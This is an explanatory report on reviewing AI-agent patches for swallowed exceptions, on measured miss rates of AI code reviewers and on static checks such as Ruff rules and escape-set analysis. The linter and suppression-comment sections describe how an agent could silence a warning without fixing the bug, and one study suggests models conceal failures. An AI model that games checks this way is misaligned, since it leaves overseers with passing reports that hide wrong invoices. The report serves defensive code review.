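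That silence may mean that the defects are rare, that reviewers miss them, or that reviewers spot them and have them fixed before merging. The last seems uncommon. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% were merged without a revision in response to feedback or a change by the reviewer, though some reviewers may have read the patch carefully and agreed with it. When people did step in, they mostly dealt with missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions, not the main function of the code.

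An agent's merge rate, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether its error handling is sound. A project would have to record what its reviewers find to know how often they catch these defects.

### A review order for error handling and dependencies

The obstacles above suggest an order that takes reviewers to the places they would otherwise skip:

1. Read the removed lines first. For each one, find where the new code does the same job, or the reason for dropping it.
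2. For every new or changed error handler, list what it catches and what the caller now receives in each case.
3. Open every caller of a function that now fails differently.
4. Question every new import and every name shared with other code, such as a cache key, an environment variable, a file path or a database column.
5. Ask for a test in which the operation fails.
6. If the patch combines a fix with new fallback behaviour, ask for two patches.

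The example patch removes four lines from `get_rate` and adds them back further down with more indentation. Every check is still there, but the line that raises `RateUnavailable` is now inside a `try` block. GitHub's option to hide whitespace changes makes a diff like this shorter, but it would also show the `raise` line as unchanged, so it is better to leave the option off when first reading a Python patch.

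The second step exposes the main defect, which is that the handler catches every failure and always gives the caller an ordinary number. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about billing yet to ask how a caller could tell that the rate is a substitute.

For the third step, a search for `get_rate` leads to the report and to `billing/invoices.py`. Both have a handler for `RateUnavailable` that can no longer run. Sometimes the direct caller doesn't handle the failure, as in the earlier upload example. The reviewer then has to follow the calls upwards to the code that handles it, or to the point where the program stops.

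Of the two new imports, `logging` is part of Python and needs no discussion. For `billing.cache`, a reviewer can ask why an exchange rate function needs billing's data, what fills `LAST_RATES`, and what the table contains after a restart. The answers reveal the hidden coupling, and if the author can't answer, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse the import.

The reviewer should ask for the test described earlier, in which the feed times out and billing must hold the invoice. They don't have to write it, but they should state the expected result.

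Finally, the patch mixes the requested fix with substitute rates that nobody asked for. The first of two separate patches would be the sound fix, which a reviewer could approve straight away. The second, if managers want it, would add yesterday's rates to the report. Two patches mean two reviews, but the person responsible for the report can then decide about old rates without delaying the fix. A review comment could cover most of this in three sentences:

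> `except Exception` also catches `RateUnavailable`, so billing would stop holding invoices when a rate is missing. Please catch only `Timeout`, raise `RateUnavailable` from it, and add a test that billing holds the invoice. Any fallback rate for the report should go in a separate pull request, without the import from billing.

The steps differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Step | Support |
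|---|---|
| Removed lines first | Advice only. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest something similar for patches with many deletions |
| What each handler catches and returns | Advice only. The Python documentation recommends narrow handlers, and many of Rahman and colleagues' respondents say they reason through critical cases |
| Opening the callers | Observation. Studies that Farrag cites found that reviewers need to know the context of a change |
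| New imports and shared names | Advice only, from Parnas and the VS Code project among others |
| A test of the failure | Indirect measurements. SWE-Gate's tests of reviewers' requirements rejected many repairs that had fixed the reported bug |
| Splitting the patch | Indirect experiment. Singh's participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, but the experiment did not test splitting |

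None of this evidence shows that reading removed lines first works better than reading from top to bottom, or that reviewers find more defects with a checklist than without one. The reason for the order is that at each step the reviewer checks something that a diff hides or makes look harmless.

A reviewer can skip most of the list for most patches. A change to a page's wording needs none of the steps, while a patch that adds an `except` line needs at least the second and third. If a team requires every reviewer to tick all six boxes on every pull request, people will soon tick them without looking.

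A team can also test whether the order works for its own reviewers. It could take old patches that turned out to be sound, add a swallowed error or an unwanted import to some of them, and give the list to half of the reviewers. It should count both the defects that each group finds and the sound patches that each group rejects, because reviewers who object to every handler would find more defects but also reject more sound patches.

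## How well AI reviewers catch these defects

A team that uses a language model as a reviewer should measure the same two error rates. The miss rate is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct patches that it rejects. Both matter because AI tools were the only reviewers on more than half of the reviewed agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined. The experiments so far cover wrong patches and bugs of many kinds, so they give only indirect evidence about swallowed errors and hidden couplings.

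### Three Claude models and 90 patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering, for a total of 810 reviews. Agents had written the patches for issues in Django, and all 90 passed SWE-bench's tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly by whether they also passed the stricter SWE-ABS tests.

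The reviewer received the issue and the whole project with the patch applied. It could read any file, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. It was prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
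|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

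All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, though the difference for Sonnet fell just short of significance in the main test. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without recorded reasoning, six of them wrong, and ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

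Knowing the project didn't seem to help Opus catch wrong patches. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could often write out lines of the official fix from memory. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, and 31% where it recalled only part. It may have compared the patches in the first group with the fix it remembered instead of checking the code, but they may also have been harder to judge.

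### Defects that reviewers named and accepted

The AI reviewers usually had a good reason for rejecting a patch. In 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, they identified the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 23 they identified part of it. In 18 of the 27 false alarms, they described a real defect that the official fix also has. Language models classified these reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

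The reviewers also described many defects and then accepted the patch. This happened in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. A review of the example patch might go wrong in the same way:

> The patch passes. The nightly report no longer fails when the feed is slow, as the issue requires. `except Exception` also catches `RateUnavailable`, so a narrower handler might be better.

The reviewer has found the first defect, but a team that reads only the verdict will merge the patch, and billing will stop holding invoices. Opus at high effort accepted 25 wrong patches but named the defect in 14 of them. Treating those remarks as rejections would have cut the miss rate from 45% to 20%. The researchers didn't sort the remarks on correct patches in the same way, so nobody knows how many false alarms that policy would add.

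A reviewer may accept such a patch because the issue doesn't seem to require the missing behaviour, and sometimes that may be right. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model judged that the issue did not require what the failing test checks. It found a clear requirement for only six. Of the other 23 patches, Opus accepted 13 (57%) at low effort and 8 (35%) at high effort. With so few patches, that difference could be due to chance.

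An existing error contract still applies when the issue doesn't mention it, so the reviewer's prompt could include an instruction to reject any unrequested change in how a function fails. Shen and colleagues used one prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether this instruction would help.

The study has other limits. Two of its three authors work on Trust My Bot, a tool that uses an AI reviewer to approve or block patches. The team preregistered hypotheses only for Opus and changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews, although the original labels led to the same conclusions about effort. Opus 5.5 itself drafted the paper and judged whether each issue required the tested behaviour. All the patches came from one project, and the paper doesn't break down miss rates by kind of defect.

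### How many wrong patches get through

A gate is a reviewer whose rejection blocks the merge. How much it improves the accepted code depends on its two error rates and on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. If w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of accepted patches that are wrong = w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) × (1 − f))

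Shen and colleagues set w to 16.7%, the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 submitted patches would be wrong and 833 correct.

| Result for 1,000 submitted patches | No reviewer | Opus, high effort | Haiku, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 167 | 76 | 85 |
| Correct patches accepted | 833 | 785 | 738 |
| Correct patches rejected | 0 | 48 | 95 |
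| Wrong patches per 1,000 accepted | 167 | 88 | 103 |
| Cost of the reviews | $0 | $120 | $8 |

Opus would remove 91 of the 167 wrong patches, but 88 of every 1,000 patches it accepted would still be wrong. About a third of its rejections would be correct patches, which someone would have to recheck. These figures are rough because the experiment included only 35 correct patches, so the measured false alarm rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

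At these prices, the reviews cost little compared with an engineer's time or one wrong $100,000 invoice. The larger risk is that people stop checking a patch once the gate has accepted it.

### Finding a bug without a report

The Claude reviewers worked from an issue that described the problem, but hidden failures often go unreported because nothing crashes. Li and colleagues built their benchmark, Active-SWE, for this situation. An agent receives a few files that contain a known bug, along with a list of bug types to look for, including silent exceptions. It has to find and repair the bug without being told what is wrong.

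The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, repaired the known bugs in 20.0% of 400 tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time with the original report and 26% without it. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, succeeded 58% of the time with the report and 17% without it.

The agents did better on exception safety than on state and lifecycle bugs. State and lifecycle bugs include stale cached data, shared state and operations in the wrong order, so this group is the closest match to `get_rate` reading a table that billing may not have filled yet. The exception safety group includes silent exceptions, but also missing null checks and unhandled exceptions. The study gives no separate rate for silent exceptions, so the better result may not apply to them.

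The 20.0% figure also understates what the agents noticed, because it counts only bugs developers had already recorded. In 75% of the tasks, according to a judge model, Opus 4.8 supported every claimed bug fix with a test that failed before its patch and passed afterwards.

### Review agents on real pull requests

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests review agents on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contains a bug that people either caught during review or fixed after the merge. The agent isn't told that there is a bug, and it succeeds if one of its five most serious comments describes the bug. Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, found 71.9% of the bugs. An older model, Opus 4.6, found 47.7%.

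Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that had escaped review, which is the more relevant figure for defects that people tend to overlook. The agents also did worse on bugs that require reasoning about code elsewhere in the project. On private company code, where more bugs were of this kind, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Some agents trusted misleading pull request descriptions or code comments, which is a risk whenever a patch's author also writes a reassuring summary.

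These detection rates look much better than those in the Claude 5.5 experiment, partly because the scoring differs. Here, an agent gets credit for describing the bug, whatever it recommends. Similar scoring would give Opus 5.5 at high effort a detection rate of 65%, because it described the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches, although it rejected only 30.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) also tests agents on known defects in pull requests, and the strongest agent detected only about a third of them. The two benchmarks use different bugs and scoring methods, so neither result is a general detection rate for AI review.

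Detection rates don't account for the unhelpful comments that a team also has to read. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 agent pull requests that had received only AI reviews and were closed without being merged. In 60.2% of them, no more than 30% of the review comments were useful. Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. People may not review the pull requests they don't want, leaving them with only AI reviews, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that AI comments cause pull requests to be rejected.

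### AIRA's trial of a model as evaluator

Only one trial asked a language model specifically about concealed failures. Parris gave the model minimax-m2 the AIRA checks and compared its answers with the AIRA scanner's on the same code. On three complete files, the scanner reported 22 failed checks, and the model marked 17 of them as passed. Those 17 included all seven failed checks in one file and all eight in a file that handles start-up. The model consistently passed the checks for swallowed exceptions, scattered fallbacks and unmarked degraded results.

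Parris takes this as a sign that models hide failures both when they write code and when they judge it. The trial is too small to support that, since it tested one model on three files from the company system that had inspired the hypothesis. Nobody confirmed that the scanner's warnings were real defects either, so the model may have been right to pass some of them.

The trial's larger figures are even weaker evidence. Across a whole project, the scanner produced 3,297 warnings and the model produced none. But the prompt was too long and the software cut part of it off, so the model couldn't report swallowed errors in any code that was missing. A fair repeat would use several current models, give each one whole files, and have people label the error handlers first.

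### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Teams often use the same model, or one from the same family, to write and review patches. The reviewer might then approve patches too readily, either because it rates its own work too highly or because it misses the same mistakes it makes when writing.

According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judge a patch to be more correct when researchers present it as the model's own. But a blind comparison in *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that style explains most of a model's preference for its own code. Claude Haiku chose its own solutions to short exercises over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Claude's extra preference for its own code disappeared when the researchers removed surface features such as documentation. A reviewer from another company might therefore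 favour a well-commented patch just as much.

Shared mistakes are a bigger concern because hiding the author's identity won't prevent them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

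That gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model family, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from a third company, did no better than Claude. Song also had to discard one run of Claude reviews whose origin was unclear, and the remaining Claude records lack the model's original output. More importantly, planted errors can't show whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself.

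In the Claude 5.5 experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 13 in common, but they had 21. Requiring approval from both would therefore still let through 38% of the wrong patches. This overlap doesn't prove that Claude models share a blind spot, since some patches are hard for any reviewer and some may not be wrong at all. A team that adds a second reviewer has reason to choose a strong model from another company, but it still shouldn't treat two approvals as independent evidence.

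### Prompts and inputs that help

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that prompts encouraging the AI reviewer to explore the project improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Using several agents together improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. The agents mostly read and searched code, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one turn in ten. Asking the reviewer for a test in which the operation fails may therefore be worthwhile, though the study doesn't report trying this.

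Smaller assignments also help. GLM-5.2 fixed none of the 20 recorded bugs when Li and colleagues asked it to repair bugs across two whole projects at once, but it fixed three when it worked through the projects a few files at a time. In another test, its success rate fell from 15% to 2.5% as the researchers widened the assignment from the relevant files to every source file.

Adding unselected context can make a reviewer worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares reviews of 350 pull requests based on the diff alone, the diff with file contents, and fuller context. Adding file contents made models worse at finding problems that depend on context. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant code from automatic searches as a significant cause of incorrect comments.

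None of these studies gave a reviewer a list of the callers of each changed function. For the example patch, the list would include billing's handler, which the diff leaves out, so supplying it is worth trying. Shen and colleagues propose testing a related input, a graph of the code's dependencies, along with review checklists and project rules. In the meantime, a team could test the caller list by running its reviewer on the same planted defects with and without it and counting the misses and false alarms each time.

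## Static checks for weakened error handling

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and can list the callers that an AI reviewer would otherwise have to find. The simplest static checks search one file for a suspicious pattern. Stronger checks compare the whole program before and after a patch and trace exceptions from function to function, so they can connect the changed lines in `rates.py` to billing's handler.

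### Rules that match a pattern

A linter usually turns source code into a syntax tree, in which each statement contains the statements nested inside it. A rule describes a pattern to search for in the tree, such as an `except` clause that names `Exception`, and the linter can find matches without any information about what the surrounding functions are for.

Ruff, a Python linter made by Astral, has a rule of this kind. According to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, the rule reports handlers for `Exception` and for the broader `BaseException`, which also covers a user's request to interrupt the program. It exempts handlers that raise the exception again or log it with a traceback, the list of calls that led to the error. The handler in the example patch logs only a one-line warning and raises nothing, so BLE001 reports it.

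The logging exemption is easy to satisfy without fixing anything. It originally covered only error-level messages, but Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)*, a later change to the rule, extended it to warnings and other levels. An agent told to clear the linter's complaint could now do this:

```diff
     except Exception as exc:
-        logging.warning("No rate for %s: %s", currency, exc)
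+        logging.warning("No rate for %s", currency, exc_info=True)
         return billing.cache.LAST_RATES.get(currency, 1.0)
```

BLE001 no longer reports the handler, and the log is more useful than before, but billing still sends the invoice for $100,000.

BLE001 ignores a bare `except:`, which names no type and catches everything. Kitaev noted this in *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*, a change that also corrected the rule's documentation. A separate rule, described in Ruff's *bare-except (E722)* (2023), covers that case, so a project needs both rules. Until August 2025, BLE001 also missed `Exception` in a tuple of types. Ruff's *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples* fixed this.

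An automatic fix can satisfy one rule without removing the defect. *Do Not Use Bare Except*, a page by the code review tool vendor Sourcery, recommends replacing `except:` with `except Exception:`. This lets users interrupt the program again, but the new handler in `get_rate` would still swallow all three failures.

Similar rules exist in other tools and languages. CodeQL has a Python check, *Except block handles ‘BaseException’*, that its developers label "very-high" precision, though the label isn't a measured rate.

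| Rule | What it reports | Main exemption | Result for the example patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff BLE001 | `except Exception`, `except BaseException` | Raises again, or logs a traceback | Reported |
| Ruff E722 | Bare `except:` | Any named type | Not reported |
| Pylint `broad-exception-caught` | `except Exception`, `except BaseException` | Raises an exception | Reported |
| CodeQL `py/catch-base-exception` | Handlers for `BaseException` | Narrower types, including `Exception` | Not reported |
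| ESLint `no-empty` (JavaScript) | Empty blocks, including handlers | A block containing a comment | A JavaScript version would pass |
| `errcheck` (Go) | Calls whose error value nobody uses | Errors assigned to `_`, unless the team turns on an option | The earlier Go version would pass |

None of these rules examines what the caller receives. A team can add one that does. Semgrep, a tool that searches for patterns written much like ordinary code, is built for custom rules, but Python's own syntax tree library is enough for a simple version:

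```python
import ast

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
        inside = list(ast.walk(node))
        returns = any(isinstance(n, ast.Return) for n in inside)
        raises = any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise) for n in inside)
        if returns and not raises:
            print(node.lineno, "returns after catching an error")
```

This reports the example patch whether or not its handler logs a traceback. It also reports the earlier refund check that returns `True` when the permission service is down, which BLE001 misses because the handler names only `ConnectionError`. But it misses `record_payment`, where the handler only logs the failed write and the "ok" comes from a line after the handler.

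### What simple rules found in large systems

The best evidence that such crude rules are worthwhile predates AI agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five distributed data storage and processing systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their normal access or their data. In 92% of those, the program detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the other failures involved incorrect error handling.

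| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share of 48 |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many types and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| Another mistake that any test running the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| A complex mistake in error handling | 34% |
| Something other than incorrect error handling | 8% |

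The first three causes, 35% in total, are visible in the code without any knowledge of the system. In one HBase failure, the program removed the record of an old section of a table and then failed to create the new sections. The handler logged "split failed" and continued, and the data was lost. The developers fixed this by adding a retry.

The developers had logged all the ignored errors except one in Redis, which is a good reason to distrust a lint exemption for handlers that log.

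Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a checker for Java programs, based on the three causes. It reports handlers that are empty or only log, handlers that contain "TODO" or "FIXME", and broad handlers that shut the program down. It skips an empty handler if the code just after it checks a variable that the `try` block was supposed to set. The researchers also configured it to ignore missing-file errors and errors during shutdown or clean-up, because most of those warnings were unimportant.

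Fixing what Aspirator reports would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. That figure is biased in the tool's favor because its rules came from those same failures. A scan of the latest versions of nine systems is a better test, although it included some of the same projects. Aspirator took at most 15 seconds per system on a laptop and produced 615 warnings from 36,745 handlers. The researchers judged 121 of the warnings to be bugs, 379 to be bad practice and 115 (19%) to be false alarms. Most of these systems already used FindBugs, an established checker with more than 400 rules.

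The true share of false alarms is probably higher. The researchers labeled cases "bad practice" when they couldn't determine the consequences. They reported 87 such cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 58 and rejected 17. The researchers then reclassified the rejected cases as false alarms. If developers had rejected the unconfirmed cases at the same rate, about 31% of all warnings would have been false alarms, so most would still have been worth reading.

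One was in HBase, where a programmer had left a handler empty with the comment "Will never happen". A timestamp large enough to overflow could trigger the error, and the empty handler could then have caused data loss. The researchers also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers.

A Java version of the example patch would pass all three of Aspirator's rules because its handler returns a value. The failures in the study also differ from a wrong invoice. Only one of the 44 failures whose symptom was an incorrect result was catastrophic by the study's definition. The study provides strong evidence that bad handlers turn small faults into outages, but little evidence about programs that continue with wrong values.

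### Checks that a patch deletes

All the rules so far check only the new code, so they can't report a deleted check such as the one in the password-reset patch. To find deletions, a tool has to compare the code before and after the patch.

The simplest method compares the syntax tree of each changed function before and after the patch, and lists every condition, `raise` statement, error-value check and assertion missing from the new tree. For the password reset, it would report that `user.is_active` and `user.has_usable_password()` no longer restrict the result. For the earlier Go patch, it would report that `if err != nil` was removed. It would give false alarms when a programmer moves a check to another function, so it is better to use the results as questions for the reviewer than to block the patch because of them.

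This comparison finds nothing in the example patch, since the line that raises `RateUnavailable` is still in `get_rate`. Comparing everything the code does would find the change. *AgenticTyper* (2026) takes that approach for a different task, in which agents add type information to old JavaScript and TypeScript projects. After each edit, a script converts the old and new versions to plain JavaScript, compares them and alerts the agent to any change in what would run. That works because adding types shouldn't change behaviour, but a bug fix has to, so the comparison for bug fixes has to cover only how each function can fail.

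### Escape sets

A function's escape set contains every exception type that can leave it and reach a caller. Robillard and Murphy (2003), in *Static Analysis to Support the Evolution of Exception Structure in Object-Oriented Systems*, give a method for calculating it, adapted from earlier work on the language Ada. For a block of ordinary code, the set combines three sources:

- exceptions that the code raises explicitly
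- exceptions from built-in operations, such as dividing by zero
- the escape sets of all the functions it calls

A `try` block removes some of these. If B is the code inside the `try`, C is the set of types that its `except` clause catches, and H is the handler, then:

Esc(try B except C with handler H) = (Esc(B) − C) ∪ Esc(H)

The minus sign removes the caught types from the set, and ∪ combines two sets. C includes every subtype of the named exception, so `except Exception` removes almost everything. The formula adds the handler's own exceptions at the end because a `try` statement doesn't catch exceptions raised in its own handlers.

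In the original `get_rate`, the call to the feed contributes `Timeout`, the `raise` line contributes `RateUnavailable`, and the conversion to a number contributes `ValueError`. The function has no `try` block, so all three escape. The agent's patch puts the same code inside a `try`, and the calculation (counting only these three types) becomes:

({Timeout, RateUnavailable, ValueError} − everything under Exception) ∪ {} = {}

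The empty set means that, as far as callers can tell, `get_rate` never fails. In the sound fix, the `try` block contains only the call to the feed. It removes `Timeout`, its handler adds `RateUnavailable`, and the rest of the function adds `RateUnavailable` and `ValueError`:

({Timeout} − {Timeout}) ∪ {RateUnavailable} ∪ {RateUnavailable, ValueError} = {RateUnavailable, ValueError}

The agent's patch removes three exception types from the escape set, while the sound fix removes one. Fault injection gave the same result earlier by running both versions with a faulty feed. Comparing escape sets gives that result without writing a test, but it can't show that `get_rate` returns 1.0 or that this number depends on billing's table.

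A static check needs another source of exception types for code outside the project. De Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis*, collected them for Java and C# from `throw` statements, declared exceptions, code comments and the libraries' published documentation. They found that documentation covered most of the possible exceptions, but they also cite a study in which 69% of methods had undocumented ones. Where documentation is missing, a tool could use the map that Tao and colleagues built for CatchAll. It records the types that programmers catch around each library call, which may differ from the types the call raises.

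### Handlers that can no longer run

The escape sets also show which handlers can still catch an exception. Billing's `try` block contains only the call to `get_rate`, whose escape set is now empty, so a tool can report billing's handler as unreachable even though it is outside the diff.

The whole check works as follows:

1. Give every function in the old version an empty escape set.
2. Recalculate each function's set from its code and the current sets of the functions it calls. Repeat until no set changes.
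3. Do the same for the new version.
4. For each function whose set changed, list the types that it lost and gained.
5. For each lost type, follow the calls upwards and list every handler that could catch it before the patch and can't now.
6. For each gained type, follow the calls upwards to the handler that now catches it, or to the point where the program stops.

The repetition in the second step is necessary because functions can call each other in a circle, so no order of calculation works for all of them in one pass. It ends because the sets can only grow and the program has a limited number of exception types. For the example patch, the result could look like this:

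```text
rates.get_rate no longer raises:
    Timeout, RateUnavailable, ValueError

Handlers that can no longer run:
    billing/invoices.py   except RateUnavailable: hold(invoice)
    report/nightly.py     except RateUnavailable: print "no rate"
```

For the sound fix, the tool would report only that `get_rate` no longer raises `Timeout`. It would list no handlers because no caller catches that type. For the earlier `upload` patch, the sixth step would trace the new `StorageError` to the scheduler, which has no handler for it.

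Robillard and Murphy used their Java tool, Jex, to look for handlers with nothing to catch in three existing programs. They found seven in the 107 `try` blocks of Mesquite, a biology application, and none in the 166 blocks of the other two programs. The compiler had accepted all seven. Because such handlers were rare, one that appears with a patch deserves attention. Some will be harmless, such as a handler left behind after a programmer removes the last call that could fail.

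Jex also listed the exception types that each broad handler could catch. One handler in Mesquite caught every kind of error and substituted a default tool, on the assumption that a certain version of a Java library was missing. Eight exception types from 12 sources could reach that handler, and not all of them meant that the library was missing. The agent made the same mistake in `get_rate` by treating every failure as a slow feed. A list of caught types beside each new broad handler would let a reviewer spot this mistake without reading the functions the handler protects.

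A handler can stay reachable even after the call it was written for stops raising the exception. Suppose billing's `try` block also called `get_fee`, which can raise `RateUnavailable` too. After the agent's patch, the handler could still run when a fee lookup fails, so a check for unreachable handlers would report nothing. De Pádua and Shang traced more than 77,000 exception flows in 16 projects and found that 22% of the distinct possible exceptions could come from more than one method, and one could come from 34. A tool should therefore also report each call that can no longer raise an exception type that a handler catches, even when other calls still can.

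The table shows how the checks apply to patches from earlier sections. "Log-only rule" means Aspirator's rule for handlers that are empty or only log, and "return rule" means the short Python check above.

| Patch | BLE001 | Return rule | Log-only rule | Escape sets compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute exchange rate | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Unsaved payment reported as "ok" | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
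| `None` for a failed customer lookup | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Refunds allowed during an outage | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Missing configuration replaced by an empty one | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Default tax rate of 0 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found, if the tool counts `KeyError` from table lookups |
| Deleted check on disabled accounts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

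Escape sets miss the last patch because the old function left out a disabled account without raising an exception. Only the comparison of deleted conditions would report the patch.

### Where the analysis goes wrong

An escape set is an estimate and can include exceptions that never occur. Jex counted every integer division as a possible failure, even where the program had already checked that the divisor wasn't zero. The problem is worse in Python, because programmers don't declare exceptions and almost any line can raise one. A full list for `get_rate` would include errors for misspelt names and exhausted memory. A practical tool could track only the exception types that the project defines or names in a handler. It would then miss new crashes caused by any other type.

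Static checks also have difficulty with calls whose target is known only when the program runs. The scheduler in the earlier example calls `job.run()`, which could run the backup job or any other. Jex would treat the call as able to reach every matching method in the packages that the user lists. If any other job can still raise `ConnectionError`, the scheduler's handler would still seem useful after the `upload` patch. De Pádua and Shang analyzed only the general version of a method to avoid overestimating the possible exceptions, so their tool could miss an exception that only the backup job raises.

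Ordinary analysis keeps a limited record of which function called which, so it can match an exception with a handler that wasn't active when the exception occurred. More elaborate methods reduce these false matches. *Pushdown Exception-Flow Analysis of Object-Oriented Programs* (2013) describes a method that keeps the complete chain of calls and reports precision "orders of magnitude" better than Doop, the leading tool at the time. In *Pruning, Pushdown Exception-Flow Analysis* (2014), Liang, Sun and colleagues also report a significant gain in precision on large Java programs, within a reasonable running time.

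Those results are for Java. *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) attributes the difficulty of analysing Python partly to functions passed around as values, code that alters other code, and exceptions that can occur almost anywhere. PyFlow is a general framework that lets developers supply the rules for a particular analysis. It might suit escape sets, but its only reported results so far are for a security analysis that tracks untrusted data.

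Some constructs defeat the calculation altogether. This version of `get_rate` has no `except` clause:

```python
def get_rate(currency):
    rate = 1.0
    try:
        rate = float(feed.fetch(currency, timeout=5).text)
    finally:
        return rate
```

The `finally` block runs whether or not the code above it fails, and returning from it discards any exception. Robillard and Murphy chose not to model this effect, so their method would wrongly report that `Timeout` and `ValueError` still escape. A simple pattern rule handles this case better, and Python has warned about such returns since version 3.14.

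The remaining false alarms come from intentional fallbacks. For example, `rate_for_display` in the report module correctly uses an old rate, if it has one, instead of letting `RateUnavailable` reach its callers. If the report had previously called `get_rate` directly, a comparison of versions could still flag this change. A reviewer would then have to judge it, because code analysis can't determine whether managers asked for yesterday's rates.

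None of these studies measures how often comparing escape sets gives a false alarm on real patches, whether written by agents or people. Aspirator's 19% false-alarm rate can't be used as an estimate because it comes from applying simple rules to carefully maintained Java systems. A team could measure its own rate by running the comparison on a few dozen merged patches and reading every report.

### Old warnings and suppression comments

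Turning on a new rule usually flags old violations, and developers who see hundreds of warnings about code they didn't write soon stop reading them. A project can avoid this by silencing the existing violations so that the rule applies only to new code. The contributor bmos (2025) proposed this for Parsons, a Python library, because nine existing handlers violated BLE001 and bmos didn't know which exceptions those handlers should catch.

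Another is to run the check on both versions and show only the findings that the patch adds. The comparison has to cover the whole project. Many teams instead show only warnings on changed lines. This works for BLE001, but it would hide the most important result for the example patch because billing's handler isn't on a changed line.

Intended exceptions to a rule need a way past it. As *Quieting the Static* (2023) explains, most modern tools let developers silence warnings through comments in the code or a configuration file. An agent that has to get a clean result from the linter can use the same means:

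```python
    except Exception as exc:  # noqa: BLE001 - report must not crash
```

The comment makes Ruff ignore this rule on this line. The reason given is true but leaves out billing. A useful reason would include what each caller receives after a failure and who asked for that behaviour. An agent writing one for this handler would have to mention invoices at a rate of 1.0.

Some agents suppress warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each warning from SonarQube, a code checker, as real or false and then either fixes or suppresses it. The agent is prompted to prefer a single-line comment to an annotation on a whole class, because the annotation could also hide warnings about code added later. However, the single-line comment in SonarQube silences every rule on that line. A Ruff comment can suppress a single rule on a single line, which avoids both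 problems.

The agents in *AgenticTyper* add a suppression comment when they can't resolve a type error without changing behaviour. They explain each comment and mark suspected bugs for a person to examine. They use `@ts-expect-error`, which makes TypeScript report an error if the line no longer needs the comment. Without such a mechanism, old suppressions accumulate. One project had to delete comments that a change to BLE001 had made pointless, in a commit titled *(project) remove blind except ruff escape warnings*. If those comments had stayed, they could have hidden a bad handler that someone later wrote on the same line.

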